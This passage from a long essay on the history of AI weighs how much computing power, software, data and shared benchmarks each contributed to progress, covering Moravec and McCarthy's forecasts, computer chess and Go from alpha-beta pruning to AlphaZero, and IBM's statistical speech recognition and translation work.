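
The problem is much worse for a program that learns. AlexNet, the image recognition program of 2012, needs roughly 1.4 billion arithmetic operations to classify one photograph. At a million operations a second, about the best a PDP-10 could do, that would take some 25 minutes (ignoring the memory, which was far too small). AlexNet would easily have passed a speed test like McCarthy's. But training it took 4.7 × 10¹⁷ operations, which would take about 15,000 years at the same speed.

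The failure of the two-day run shows that nobody knew how to do vision by brute force, but not why. A shortage of computing power could have been part of the reason, though more power alone would not have been enough. A computer a million times faster than the PDP-10 could have trained AlexNet in under a week, but only if somebody had also supplied the network's design and more than a million labelled photographs.

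### Moravec's later forecasts

Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, looked back on how his forecasts had changed.

| Date of forecast | Operations per second to match the brain | When computers would reach that |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-1970s | 1 trillion | In about 10 years, with an effort like the Apollo programme |
| Late 1970s | 1 trillion | In about 20 years, in a supercomputer |
| Mid-1980s | 10 trillion | About 2020 or 2030, for $10,000 |
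| Late 1990s | 100 trillion | About 2030, for $1,000 |

Moravec's target rose a hundredfold, the Apollo-sized project never happened, and computing got cheaper more slowly than he had expected. The doubling times he published in 1998 imply about a 64-fold improvement between 1976 and 1986, compared with the thousandfold he had predicted.

Moravec's 1998 estimate of the brain's computing power started from the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. The retina detects edges and movement at about a million points, ten times a second, and a computer needs about 100 instructions for each detection, or a billion instructions a second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gives 100 trillion instructions a second for the whole brain. In a published comment on the paper, Anders Sandberg instead counted signals passing between groups of neurons and got a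 figure 100 times higher. He also doubted that the retina, a flat and highly specialised structure, was a good guide to the rest of the brain. If computing power doubles every year or two, a hundredfold error shifts the predicted date when computers match the brain by about seven to thirteen years.

Moravec also made the new argument that AI researchers had missed out on three decades of growth in computing power. Computers in general became about 100,000 times as powerful between 1960 and 1990, but the ones AI researchers used stayed at around a million instructions a second. Moravec (1998), in *Power and Presence*, explained that the researchers' budgets had shrunk as fast as prices. They had $10 million machines in the mid-1960s, $1 million machines in the 1970s and $10,000 workstations by the late 1980s. After 1990 their computers began to improve, and soon programs were reading text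 and recognising speech, and robots were driving across the country.

This is better evidence than the comparison with brains, because it concerns what AI programs did. But other things also changed in the 1990s, including the methods and the amount of data. The economist Robin Hanson (1998), in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, also pointed out that Moravec's examples came from fields such as chess and speech recognition, which many researchers had avoided because they thought computing power was the obstacle there. They had chosen problems where they thought the obstacle was how much a program knew. Progress in fields such as chess is weak evidence about those problems.

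Hanson also asked whether Moravec would fire most AI researchers and spend the money on supercomputers for the rest. Moravec gave an example in which a thousand researchers with ordinary computers would have powerful enough machines in year 20, while ten researchers with $10 million computers would have them in year 14. He didn't recommend firing the others, because he thought ten people couldn't do enough trial and error in that time. He said computing power set the pace under current conditions, but other bottlenecks would limit progress in extreme cases. This position was more modest than his 1976 one and closer to McCarthy's.

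### How the two positions have held up

Moravec's last hardware forecast was very good. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a graphics card for home computers, went on sale in 2022 for $1,599, or less than $900 in 1998 money. It can do about 83 trillion arithmetic operations a second, but only when it can do many calculations in parallel. Most of the calculations in a neural network can be done this way.

People who owned that much computing power still did not have a human-level machine at home. Moravec had estimated the computing power needed to run a mind, and the systems that came closest needed far more to train. At 100 trillion operations a second, training GPT-4 would take about 6,700 years. Moravec did recognize in 1998 that training and use could happen on different machines. He expected large computers at the factory to learn from examples and pass the results to cheap robots, which is close to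 how companies now train and distribute small models. In his 1976 essay, he had described better programming languages and faster searches but written almost nothing about programs that learn.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, rejects this way of forecasting in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021). The essay includes an imaginary Moravec who promises human-level AI by about 2010, though Moravec's own account gives later dates for an affordable machine. Yudkowsky's underlying objection is still a good one. Brains and computer programs may use computation so differently that a brain's computing power is a poor guide to how much a program needs.

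McCarthy was right that the ideas of 1976 were not enough. A faster computer would have let the hand-written programs of the time produce the same answers sooner and let search programs look further ahead, but it would not have turned them into language models. Even his billion-fold increase looks too small for the approach researchers eventually took, because a computer a billion times as fast as a PDP-10 would need more than 600 years to train GPT-4.

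McCarthy's claim that existing computers were fast enough is harder to judge. Nobody has written the program that would prove it, but that doesn't show that nobody could. McCarthy (2007), in *What is Artificial Intelligence?*, said again that the computers of thirty years earlier had been fast enough. In a set of slides, he also said that neither another thousandfold increase in speed nor bigger neural networks would lead to human-level AI, which would take "Maybe 5 years. Maybe 500 years." He underestimated what bigger networks could do. The vision researcher Albanie, in *Reflections on 2025*, recalls spending months on carefully designed methods, only for a simple system with far more pretraining compute to beat them in early 2021. Albanie traces the lesson back to Moravec's essay, and Gwern (2026), in *30 Questions for Hans Moravec*, calls Moravec vindicated.

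That is fair to Moravec's view of the route, but not to his claim that the solutions were already known. Computing power was probably the main limit on his own project in 1976. The largest scientific computers were about 100 times as fast as his PDP-10, and one of them would have cut his processing time from several minutes a frame to a few seconds. He also had a list of improvements to try. It is much less clear that McCarthy's work on reasoning and common sense would have gained as much from the same machine.

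McCarthy also had a different standard of success. In 2007 he wrote that when a computer needs a great deal of computation to do a task as well as people, its designers don't understand the mechanisms needed to do it efficiently. He applied this to chess programs, which by then played at grandmaster level.

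## Chess and Go: measuring what faster computers contributed

Moravec and McCarthy could only argue about what a faster computer would do for the programs of their day, but in chess people have tested it. Anyone can run an old chess program on a new computer, or slow a new program down to the speed of an old computer, and count the wins. Chess also has a common scale of strength, the Elo rating. A player rated 100 points above an opponent should score about 64%, counting a draw as half a win, and a player 200 points above should score about 76%. Garry Kasparov, the world champion when computers caught up, was rated about 2850.

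In 1958 Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon completed a chess program that combined selective search with rules of thumb from well-known chess strategy, according to the Computer History Museum's *The Minimax Algorithm and Alpha-Beta Pruning*. The programming magazine Dr. Dobb's reports that the program still took more than an hour per move.

The three wrote that anyone who built a successful chess machine would seem to have "penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor", in a passage quoted in Kao and Venkatachalam (2018), *Human and Machine Learning*. Simon and Newell (1958), *Heuristic Problem Solving*, the published version of a speech given on November 14, 1957, predicted that a computer would be chess champion within ten years, on the sole condition that the rules let computers compete. In 1967 Mac Hack became the first program to play in a tournament. It lost four games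 and drew one, according to Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*. The prediction came true thirty years late, with a machine that examined over a hundred million positions a second.

### How a program looks ahead

A chess program looks ahead a certain number of plies (a ply is one move by one side) and scores the positions it reaches, largely by counting pieces. It then works backwards, assuming each side picks its best move.

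Suppose the program has found that move A leaves it 5 points ahead against the best reply. It turns to move B, and the first reply it tries leaves it only 3 points ahead. The opponent can therefore hold the program's lead to 3 points or less if it plays B. That makes B worse than A, so a program using alpha-beta pruning skips the other replies to B.

The saving is greatest when the program tries the best moves first. *Computer Chess and Search* (Marsland, 1991) gives an average of about 35 legal moves per position. A full search to an even depth of D plies then ends in 35^D positions, which pruning reduces to 2 × 35^(D/2) − 1 at best.

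| Plies ahead | Final positions, full search | Final positions, best case with pruning | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,225 | 69 | 18-fold |
| 4 | 1.5 million | 2,449 | 613-fold |
| 8 | 2.3 trillion | 3 million | 750,000-fold |
| 12 | 3.4 × 10¹⁸ | 3.7 billion | 920 million-fold |

Alpha-beta pruning is thus a scale-dependent innovation, meaning that the amount of compute it replaces depends on how much is available. It helps modestly when a computer searches two plies ahead and is indispensable at twelve. Marsland traces the method to Newell, Shaw and Simon's work in 1958 and, before that, to McCarthy's group at MIT. Programmers therefore had the idea decades before the computers that would benefit most from it existed.

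### What one more ply is worth

With good pruning, each additional ply multiplies the work by about the square root of 35, or roughly six. Ken Thompson, a computer scientist at Bell Labs (not the Thompson of the 2022 paper), measured how much that extra work improved play. He had his chess machine, Belle, play against versions of itself that differed only in how many plies ahead they searched.

*A New Self-Play Experiment in Computer Chess* (Heinz, 2000) reports that in an experiment published in 1982, each extra ply added an average of 246 Elo points over 100 games at depths of 3 to 8 plies. In a second experiment, with Joe Condon, published in 1983, the average gain was 217 points per ply over 300 games at 4 to 9 plies. The program was the same throughout, so the difference in strength came from computation alone.

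The figures are imprecise because each pair of versions played only 20 games. A score of 15 out of 20 suggests a gap of about 190 points, but by the usual formula for sampling error the true gap could be from about 40 to 480. Heinz argued that at least 1,000 games per match were necessary, and played 17,150 with a commercial program, Fritz 6, at depths of 5 to 12 plies. The deeper-searching version still won more games than it lost, but its advantage shrank as both versions searched deeper, with its share of wins falling and more games ending in draws.

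Tournament results also counted against Simon's selective search. At the 1980 world computer championship, Belle tied with Chaos, one of the few remaining selective programs, and won the playoff convincingly. Marsland called this perhaps the best evidence yet that deeper search more than makes up for missing knowledge, though a single playoff is weak evidence. Cray Blitz, the 1983 champion, had also begun as a selective program. Its programmers found that discarding moves early often saved too little time to justify the risk, and they abandoned selective search when they got a faster computer.

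### Deep Blue

IBM's Deep Blue lost to Kasparov by 4–2 in February 1996 and beat him by 3½–2½ in May 1997. Campbell, Hoane and Hsu, who built the machine, describe it in *Deep Blue* (2001). The 1997 version had 480 special-purpose chess chips and averaged 126 million positions a second in its longer searches, or about 23 billion in three minutes. It searched about twelve plies ahead along every line, and further along lines in which one side keeps forcing the other's reply. Without pruning, 23 billion positions would have covered fewer than seven plies.

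Deep Blue only partly deserves its reputation as a triumph of brute force. Its chips scored positions on more than 8,000 features, such as trapped pieces and king safety. People chose those features and worked on how much weight to give each one. After Deep Blue lost to Kasparov in 1996, the team more than doubled the number of chips, but it judged the search already good enough and spent the "vast majority" of its time on scoring. The team added some features to address specific faults in the games against Kasparov and in practice games against the grandmaster Joel Benjamin. Hsu (1999), in *IBM's deep blue chess grandmaster chips*, called speed "secondary", though still important.

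Deep Blue's search was also partly selective. Its builders gave up about two plies of uniform depth so that it could search forcing lines more deeply, because they knew that strong players calculate such lines further than any uniform search could.

It is hard to say why Deep Blue won the rematch. When planning its hardware before 1996, the team assumed that a tenfold increase in speed was worth 200 rating points. By that rule, the rise from 50–100 million positions a second to 126 million would have added 20 to 80 points. Kasparov scored a point and a half less than in the first match, but six games are too few to show how much the new scoring of positions added. But by the same rule, a Deep Blue a hundred times slower would have been 400 rating points weaker and would have had little chance against Kasparov, however well its builders had tuned it.

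### Dividing the gains

Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, collected decades of ratings for chess and Go programs and compared their improvement with estimates of the gain from faster hardware. The best chess programs had gained about 50 Elo points a year over four decades, and about half of that could have come from hardware. Go programs had improved by about one stone a year (a stone is a free extra move given to the weaker player), and roughly half of that could also have come from hardware.

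Grace described these estimates as very noisy. In 2008, for example, a Swedish ratings list moved to computers with twice the processor speed and four times as many cores. At about the same time, it added Deep Rybka 3, a much stronger program than its predecessors. The top rating jumped, and only a comparison with other lists, which had not changed their hardware, showed that both the faster computers and the new program had contributed.

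Thompson and colleagues credit computing power with far more of the improvement. They examined 31 chess programs from 1957 to 2019 and found that a tenfold increase in computing power was associated with a gain of 242 points. They attribute 88% of the variation in strength to differences in computing power and the remaining 12% to everything else, including better algorithms.

That understates the role of software. Hardware and software improved at the same time, so a calculation that includes only hardware attributes some of the software gains to hardware. In their data, computing power grew 38% a year, which at 242 points per tenfold increase comes to 34 points. Ratings rose by 37.6 points a year, leaving less than 4 for software. But Grace reports that on equivalent hardware, Rybka 4.1 was about 200 points stronger than Rybka 1.1, the best program of 2006. Software therefore added about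 40 points a year over the five years between them.

Thompson and colleagues defend their causal reading by citing experiments in which engineers gave programs more computing power, and the large sums people paid for it. This is good evidence that computing power helps, but it doesn't show that software contributed little. Their result for Go is also less one-sided. Across 104 programs, a tenfold increase in computing power was associated with 246 more points, but computing power accounted for only 49% of the variation.

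The pattern of gains also suggests that hardware and software improved together. When a single program gets more computing power, each doubling tends to add less playing strength than the one before, as in Heinz's experiment and in tests of Go programs that Grace cites. But across six decades of different programs, the gain from each tenfold increase stayed roughly constant, probably because programmers kept writing new software that could make use of the new machines.

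Tests that swap programs and computers avoid much of this problem. In *Measuring hardware overhang*, Hippke (2020) imitated slower machines by limiting how many positions Stockfish 8, a leading modern program, could examine. The program matched Kasparov's rating at the speed of a 100-megahertz 486, an ordinary desktop processor in 1994. With better software, a home computer could have played at the champion's level three years before Deep Blue did. Hippke estimated that modern software was worth a 100- to 1,000-fold increase in compute, although the advantage shrank on the slowest machines. The test gave the program more memory than a 1994 computer would have had.

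*Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (Hippke, 2021) first matched Rebel 6, a strong program of the 1990s, against a recent version of Stockfish on a modern computer. Rebel lost all 1,000 games, so the gap was too wide to measure. The paper then compared Stockfish 3, from 2013, with Stockfish 13, from 2021. The older version needed about 32 times as much computing to play evenly with the newer one. Good home processors had become about eight times faster over those years, and an eightfold increase in computing gave the older version 189 rating points.

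Hippke compared those 189 points with the gap between the two versions, which was 379 points on a public ratings list and 631 in the developers' own tests, and concluded that hardware explained 30% to 50% of progress. The real share looks smaller, because both gaps were measured on equivalent hardware and so reflect only software. The gain from faster processors must be added to each gap, which makes hardware's share 189 of 568 points, or a third, using the ratings list, and 189 of 820, or 23%, using the developers' tests. All the games were very fast, at 30 seconds or less, and the shares could differ in slower play.

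Some of this "software" also took a lot of computing to produce. Since version 12, Stockfish has scored positions with a neural network trained on a huge number of them. Christiano (2021) pointed out in *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* that developers also discover chess knowledge by running very large numbers of games. A programmer in 1994 could have run the finished Stockfish 8, but could not practically have done all the testing that went into it.

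Christiano also distinguished software that is simply better from software that is better suited to big computers. In one of his hypothetical cases, a new program can beat an old one using 1% of the old computer's power, while the old program would need 10,000 times the new computer's power to catch up. The improvement is worth a factor of 100 on the old computer and 10,000 on the new one, so no single figure describes how much the software improved.

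### AlphaGo and AlphaZero

Go was much harder for computers than chess. After one move by each side, there are 400 possible positions in chess and about 130,000 in Go. Programmers also had no good way to score a Go position, because counting pieces is much less informative than in chess. In 2006 they addressed this with Monte Carlo tree search, which judges a position by playing many games from it to the end, partly at random, and concentrates on the moves that are doing well. Programs soon reached the level of an advanced amateur on a small board.

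AlphaGo, built by Google's DeepMind, added neural networks. One network, trained on the games of strong human players and then on games against itself, suggested promising moves for the search to explore. Another estimated who was winning, which helped the search evaluate the positions it reached. AlphaGo beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 in 2015 and Lee Sedol, one of the best players in history, 4–1 in 2016. Thompson and colleagues estimate very roughly that it used at least 7,500 times as much computing power as Deep Blue.

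In 2017 DeepMind stopped training on human games. AlphaGo Zero started with random parameters and was given only the rules. It chose each move by searching, using a single network to suggest moves and estimate who would win. Because the search looked ahead, its choice was usually better than the network's first suggestion. DeepMind then trained the network to predict the search's choices and the eventual winner, which improved the next round of searches. AlphaZero used the same method for chess and shogi (Japanese chess) as well as Go.

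AlphaGo Zero beat the version that had played Lee by 100 games to none. It ran on one machine with four of Google's AI chips, while the earlier version had been spread over many machines, so the gain didn't come from more computing power during play. DeepMind also compared network designs trained on the same games and found that two design changes each added about 600 Elo points. Search still mattered a great deal, since the network alone was rated about 3,050, compared with more than 5,100 with search.

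To train AlphaZero, DeepMind used 5,000 chips to generate practice games, 44 million of them for chess. AlphaZero then beat Stockfish in a 1,000-game match, winning 155 games and losing 6. It examined about 60,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 60 million, but did far more arithmetic on each one. AlphaZero learned where to look by playing itself, whereas Simon had expected people to supply that knowledge.

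Arthur Samuel's draughts program learned from self-play in the 1950s, and Gerald Tesauro's backgammon program reached nearly championship level that way in 1992. Hippke estimates that Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero, would play at a rating of about 3000 on a 200-megahertz Pentium, a home processor of the 1990s. But nobody in the 1990s had the computing power to train it. Training compute therefore limited learned chess, even though better software could have produced a champion on the computers people already had.

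### The Bitter Lesson

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, drew on this history in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) to argue that general methods which can use more and more computation eventually win "by a large margin". Researchers tend to plan as if their computing power were fixed, so the obvious way to improve a program is to build in what people know about the problem. This helps at first, but computing soon becomes much cheaper, the hand-built knowledge gets in the way, and a simpler method overtakes the program.

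Sutton named search and learning as two methods that seem to keep improving with more computation. In chess, researchers who had tried to capture human understanding were dismayed to lose to deep search. In Go, by Sutton's account, researchers' efforts to avoid search proved "irrelevant, or worse" once others applied search and learning on a large scale. He found the same pattern in speech recognition and computer vision. He advised building in methods for making discoveries rather than the discoveries people have already made.

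Go supports this advice well, since AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind trained without human games, was stronger than the earlier versions that used them. Chess supports it in the long run, because Stockfish's developers replaced their hand-written scoring with a neural network. Deep Blue, the machine that beat Kasparov, is a poorer example than Sutton suggests, because it contained thousands of hand-chosen features and its builders thought improving them was the best use of their time.

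In chess, software contributed about half of the progress or more, so the measurements rule out the claim that better algorithms hardly matter there. People sometimes read that claim into Sutton's essay. Hippke, for example, paraphrases it as crediting algorithms with a factor of two or less, a figure Sutton never gave. The measurements are a much weaker test of what Sutton wrote, because they count both better search methods and hand-written rules about bishops as software, and he favoured only the first. Testing his claim would require dividing the software gains into general methods and built-in chess knowledge, which neither Grace nor Hippke attempted.

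The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied within a week of Sutton's essay that human ingenuity had moved elsewhere rather than disappeared. People still designed the networks, and image recognition relied on convolution, a design that builds in the assumption that an object looks the same wherever it is in a picture. The essay mentions convolution, but only as a small exception. The psychologist Gary Marcus had made a similar point about AlphaGo in 2018, noting that DeepMind had built in its tree search, a human invention, and the program had not learned it. Both objections are fair, and they narrow the essay's lesson. Some built-in structure helps a program use more computation, and the essay gives no rule for recognising such structure in advance.

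A more serious objection is that games suit this approach unusually well. The rules of Go fit on a page, so a computer can simulate the game perfectly and determine with certainty who won. AlphaZero could therefore use computing power to generate as much data as it needed, in the form of games labelled with the correct result. One commenter on Christiano's question also warned that people who study progress choose chess because its record is long and steady, which makes it unrepresentative of problems in general.

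These later programs could use computing power to generate their own training data through self-play, so a shortage of examples could hardly show up as a separate limit. Most tasks don't allow this. A translation program, for example, can't check whether its French is right through self-play, so people have to supply examples of French.

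## Speech recognition and translation: the turn from rules to statistics

The Canadian parliament publishes its debates in both English and French, so years of translated examples already existed for that pair of languages. In the late 1980s a group at IBM used the debates to train a program that learned which French words correspond to which English ones. The group had come to translation from speech recognition, where it had been replacing hand-written rules with statistics since 1972. The case that data limited progress is strongest in these two fields, because the statistical methods needed far more text than anyone had put into machine-readable form.

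Frederick Jelinek, who led the group, had trained in information theory, the mathematics of sending messages over unreliable channels. Jelinek recalled in *The Dawn of Statistical ASR and MT* (2009) that IBM worried computers would become so fast that customers would stop wanting better ones, and speech recognition was likely to need a lot of computing. ARPA, the US defence research agency now called DARPA, had started a six-year speech project in 1971. By Jelinek's account, its teams relied on stored sound patterns and hand-written rules, except for two graduate students, Jim and Janet Baker, whose statistical system was clearly the best. Jelinek was not a neutral judge, since he used similar methods and later persuaded IBM to hire the Bakers.

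### Choosing the likeliest sentence

Jelinek's group treated speech as a message that had passed through a noisy channel. The speaker has a sentence W in mind, the computer receives a sound A, and the task is to find the W that is most probable given A. Bayes' rule, which dates from the eighteenth century, turns this around:

P(W | A) = P(A | W) × P(W) / P(A)

P(A) is the same for every candidate sentence, so the program can ignore it and pick the sentence with the largest P(A | W) × P(W). The channel probability, P(A | W), is the chance of hearing this sound if the speaker said W. The language-model probability, P(W), is the chance that anyone would say W.

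Suppose a microphone picks up something between "the ship sank" and "the chip sank". With invented numbers, the program might compare them like this:

| Candidate | Channel probability | Language-model probability | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| the ship sank | 0.0002 | 0.000005 | 1 × 10⁻⁹ |
| the chip sank | 0.0005 | 0.00000025 | 1.25 × 10⁻¹⁰ |

The sound fits "chip" two and a half times better than "ship", but "the ship sank" is 20 times more likely in English than "the chip sank". Combining the two makes "ship" eight times more likely overall, without a handwritten rule about ships.

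The group estimated the language model's probabilities by counting word sequences in a collection of text. John Cocke, an IBM colleague, suggested the simplifying assumption they used, that each word depends only on the two before it. If "the ship" occurs 400 times and "sank" comes next in 20 of those cases, the probability of "sank" after "the ship" is 0.05. If "the chip" also occurs 400 times but "sank" follows it only once, the probability is 0.0025.

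Many linguists thought this approach was hopeless. In 1957 Noam Chomsky pointed out that neither "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" nor the same words in reverse order had ever occurred in English, and argued that any statistical model would therefore reject both equally, though only the first is grammatical. In 1969 he called the probability of a sentence "an entirely useless" notion (quoted in Ney, *Statistical Approach to ASR and NLP*, 2012). Pure counting does have this problem, because it gives every unseen sequence a probability of zero. Jelinek's group avoided it by also using the frequencies of word pairs and single words, so that an unseen sentence could still score well if its parts were common. The linguist Mark Liberman notes in the obituary *Fred Jelinek* (2010) that later work showed Chomsky's claim about all statistical models to be false.

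Mixing in shorter sequences reduced the need for text but did not remove it. A vocabulary of 5,000 words allows 125 billion three-word sequences, and a collection of 100 million words contains less than 0.1% of them.

### Looking for text

In the 1970s even a million suitable words were hard to find. Peter Brown and Robert Mercer, two members of the group, described the search in *Twenty Years of Bitext* (2013). The group wanted natural English sentences with a vocabulary of only a thousand words, about the most it could handle. IBM's manuals used too many different words, and so did the Voice of America's broadcasts in simplified English. Typists copied out about a million words of children's books, but their vocabulary was also too large. Finally the group obtained the US patent office's laser patents and found a million and a half words in sentences that kept to a thousand-word vocabulary.

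The group already had a million words that it chose not to use, so a shortage of data was not the only obstacle. Its methods and machines could not yet handle ordinary English. By 1984 they could recognize a vocabulary of 5,000 words at close to the speed of speech, but only if the speaker paused after every word and had first trained the system on their own voice.

Larger collections followed, including 20 million words of news reports and 60 million from a publisher of Braille books. The largest, about 100 million words, came from testimony in the US government's antitrust suit against IBM. IBM had filled a huge room with keypunch operators to type it up.

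### Learning French from parliament

Cocke heard about the Canadian parliamentary debates, known as Hansard, from a stranger on a plane. The group at first used only the English half, to improve its language model. It tried the French half in 1987 or 1988, while Jelinek was away on summer holiday. Asked in 2013 why they had chosen translation, Mercer said it was probably because of the Hansard data. Brown added that they would have worked on Japanese if the data had been in Japanese, but with a lot less success.

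They reused the speech formula, replacing the sound with a French sentence F and the speaker's words with an English sentence E. The program searched for the E that maximised P(F | E) × P(E), as if the French speaker had thought of an English sentence and translated it. Brown, Della Pietra and colleagues described five models for estimating P(F | E) in *The Mathematics of Statistical Machine Translation* (1993).

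Hansard shows which sentences correspond but not which words do. Suppose the only examples are "the house / la maison" and "the flower / la fleur". At first, any French word is an equally likely translation of any English word, so "the" and "house" each get half the credit for "la" and half for "maison". After the program does the same for the second pair, "the" has one full credit for "la" and half a credit each for "maison" and "fleur". The estimated probability that "the" produces "la" therefore rises from 1/3 to 1/2. In the next round, "maison" is twice as likely to have come from "house" as from "the", so "house" gets two-thirds of the credit for it. The probability of "la" for "the" rises to 60%, and more rounds bring it closer to 100%.

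This procedure, the EM algorithm, dates from the 1970s. The simplest of the five models applies it while ignoring word order, and the second accounts for word positions. The third lets one English word produce several French ones, as when "implemented" becomes "mis en application". The fourth can learn that French adjectives tend to follow their nouns. The fifth corrects a fault in the third and fourth, which assigned probability to impossible arrangements, such as two words in the same place. Each simpler model provides starting values for a more complicated one.

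Brown and colleagues trained the models on 1,778,620 pairs of sentences. The vocabularies allowed 2.4 billion pairings of an English word with a French one, but only about 25 million occurred in the same pair of sentences. After twelve rounds of training, 1.7 million pairings were left, or about 39 French words for each English one. The program gave "le" a probability of 0.497 as the translation of "the", followed by "la" and "les". The training took less than 100 megabytes of memory.

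The results are good evidence that a computer can find word correspondences without being told anything about French, but the paper did not test how well the system translated. Kevin Knight, a translation researcher, pointed out to Brown and Mercer in 2013 that they had measured how well their models fitted the training sentences but not new ones. Brown said at the same event that the system "wasn't very successful" until others improved it.

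In 1988, an anonymous reviewer of the group's first translation paper complained that "the crude force of computers is not science". Jelinek remembered the paper being rejected, but Brown said the conference accepted it. *A Pendulum Swung Too Far* (2011) cites an analysis of about 16,500 computational linguistics papers that dates the field's turn to statistics from 1988.

The group was less opposed to linguistics than its reputation suggests. Jelinek did say that his error rate fell whenever he fired a linguist, and Mercer insisted it was true. But Brown explained that they had used statistics mainly because they didn't know any linguistics. After a two-week French course, Mercer compiled the forms of 12,000 French verbs, and Brown began studying grammar. They added rules for questions and complex tenses, which shrank the vocabulary and improved the estimates.

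### A thousand times more text

While trying to build a better grammar checker, two Microsoft researchers ran the best test of what more data could do. In *Scaling to Very Very Large Corpora for Natural Language Disambiguation*, Banko and Brill (2001) gave learning programs sentences with a word missing and had them choose between commonly confused words, such as "then" and "than". Any well-edited text already contains the right answers, so nobody had to label the examples by hand. They collected a billion words, a thousand times more than anyone had used for this task, and trained each program on larger and larger portions. They then tested the programs on a separate million words from the *Wall Street Journal*.

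Averaged over ten sets of words, accuracy kept rising all the way to a billion words, by roughly the same amount for each tenfold increase in text. Banko and Brill gave exact figures for two of the sets:

| Training text | then / than | among / between |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million words | 96.2% | 81.8% |
| The same, plus 100 million words labelled by programs | 97.2% | 82.7% |
| The same, plus 500 million words labelled by programs | 95.9% | 82.5% |
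| 1 billion words with correct answers | 98.8% | 90.2% |

With a thousand times more text, errors fell by about two-thirds on the first pair and by nearly half on the second. For the middle rows, ten programs voted on the missing words, and Banko and Brill kept only the unanimous answers. This helped a little at first, but mistakes accumulated, so more text was not enough without reliable answers.

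The ranking of the methods also changed. In a companion paper, *Mitigating the Paucity-of-Data Problem*, Banko and Brill reported that one simple program was among the best when trained on a million words and the worst when trained on a billion. It looked only at the words on either side of the gap and chose whichever word had most often appeared between them, which probably limited how much it could gain from further examples. The worst method trained on about 20 million words beat the best one trained on a million, so at that scale a twentyfold increase in text made more difference than the choice of algorithm.

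This experiment comes very close to the counterfactual test, because Banko and Brill changed the data and kept the methods the same. It shows that data was the limiting input for this task at a million words, but not that it always would be. They examined a sample of the errors that one program still made after a billion words and judged that more text might fix 57% of them. Fixing another 42% required information that the program did not use, such as the meaning of a more distant part of the sentence. Computing was also a constraint, since they could not run one of their five programs on more than 100 million words.

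Most tasks also need people to supply the correct answers. Banko and Brill estimated that checking the part of speech of every word in a billion-word collection would take 1.5 million hours and cost $15 million at $10 an hour.

In 2009 the Google researchers Halevy, Norvig and Pereira argued in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data* that speech recognition and translation had succeeded before apparently easier tasks because examples of them were already plentiful. People transcribe speech and translate documents every day for their own purposes, but nobody labels parts of speech in ordinary life. The paper also argued that simple models with a lot of data beat elaborate models with less, and Pereira's summary (2009) advised researchers to stop acting as if their goal were elegant theories.

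They had written an essay rather than run an experiment, and Google had more text than almost anyone. But people with less reason to like the conclusion had similar experiences. Brown and Mercer had expected language models to improve through cleverer questions about the preceding words, and were surprised to learn in 2013 that Google simply counted five-word sequences. Philip Resnik, who chaired the discussion, said it was depressing to spend a year on an interesting idea and then find that doubling the text for the language model helped more. Another participant, Bob Moore, replied that the growth of text was levelling off for the major languages, and that Swahili and English would never have as much translated text as French and English. He thought easy gains from data had kept researchers from working on better models.

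### Shared tests

Some researchers give much of the credit to a fourth input, a trusted way of measuring progress. In the 1960s American speech and translation research had a poor reputation, largely because of John Pierce, an executive at Bell Labs. A committee he chaired persuaded the US government in 1966 to stop funding machine translation. Three years later he wrote that people in speech recognition behaved like "mad inventors", building elaborate systems that failed in obscure ways and from which nobody learned anything.

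ARPA's speech project of the 1970s did little to answer him. Its managers declared it a success because it met its goals, but Jelinek thought the test sentences were too easy. He measured difficulty by perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words that could come next. The project's sentences had a perplexity of about 2, compared with about 7 for even the artificial sentences in IBM's first experiments.

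When Charles Wayne started a new speech programme at DARPA in 1986, he made every group work on the same task, with the same data and an automatic score. In *50 years of data science* (2017), the statistician David Donoho calls this arrangement the common task framework. It consists of a public set of training examples, competitors who all try to predict the same thing, and a referee who scores their programs on hidden examples, so that nobody can win by memorising the answers. Donoho describes the combination of this framework with a focus on prediction as the "secret sauce" of machine learning.

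Liberman's case for the method is mainly about how it helped research. A newcomer could start at once, since the task and data were ready. Funders could see steady improvement even without a product, and they kept paying for decades. Small gains eventually made speech recognition and translation useful, without any major breakthrough. *Emerging trends*, a tribute to Wayne, adds that automatic scoring let researchers try a change, keep it if the score rose and try another. Many groups found taking part so valuable that they joined without funding.

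The computer scientist Benjamin Recht offers a different reason in his 2026 book *The Irrational Decision*. According to Henry Farrell's review, *AI has limits, even if many AI people can't see them*, Recht thinks nobody can predict which problems machine learning will solve, or fully explain why one method beats another. Researchers can still compare methods without a theory by holding a competition on shared data, though Recht also warns that such tests favour tasks that suit machines.

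This is a plausible account of how many modest ideas became a large improvement, but the evidence is mostly testimony from people who took part or admired the results. No comparable field had the same computers and text but lacked shared tests. The tests also came with training data, so some of their benefit came from the data. IBM's group had been comparing methods on fixed data since the 1970s and still needed more text and faster machines.

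### What arrived last

The mathematician Warren Weaver suggested translating by statistics in 1949, almost forty years before IBM tried it. Some of the delay was mathematical, because the EM algorithm did not exist yet. But most of the theory was available by the late 1970s, so the remaining explanations are a lack of computing power, text and willingness to try.

Early computers were not powerful enough for these methods. ENIAC, the first general-purpose electronic computer, could store twenty ten-digit numbers. The CDC 6600, a supercomputer of the 1960s, had about 2 megabytes of memory by Mercer's figures, a fiftieth of the limit set for the 1993 models. A smaller version would have fitted on a smaller machine, and in 1990 the group published results from only 40,000 sentence pairs. But even on the workstations of the late 1980s, translating a ten-word sentence took ten minutes. Richard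 Sutton's essay lists speech recognition among the successes of computation, and he is right that these methods could not have run much earlier.

Money could have relieved the shortage of text, whereas no amount of it would have bought a 1990 workstation in 1965. The French half of the 1993 training data came to about 29 million words. At 60 words a minute, typing both halves from the printed debates would have taken one typist roughly 16,000 hours, or eight years. IBM paid for far more typing than that to defend itself in court.

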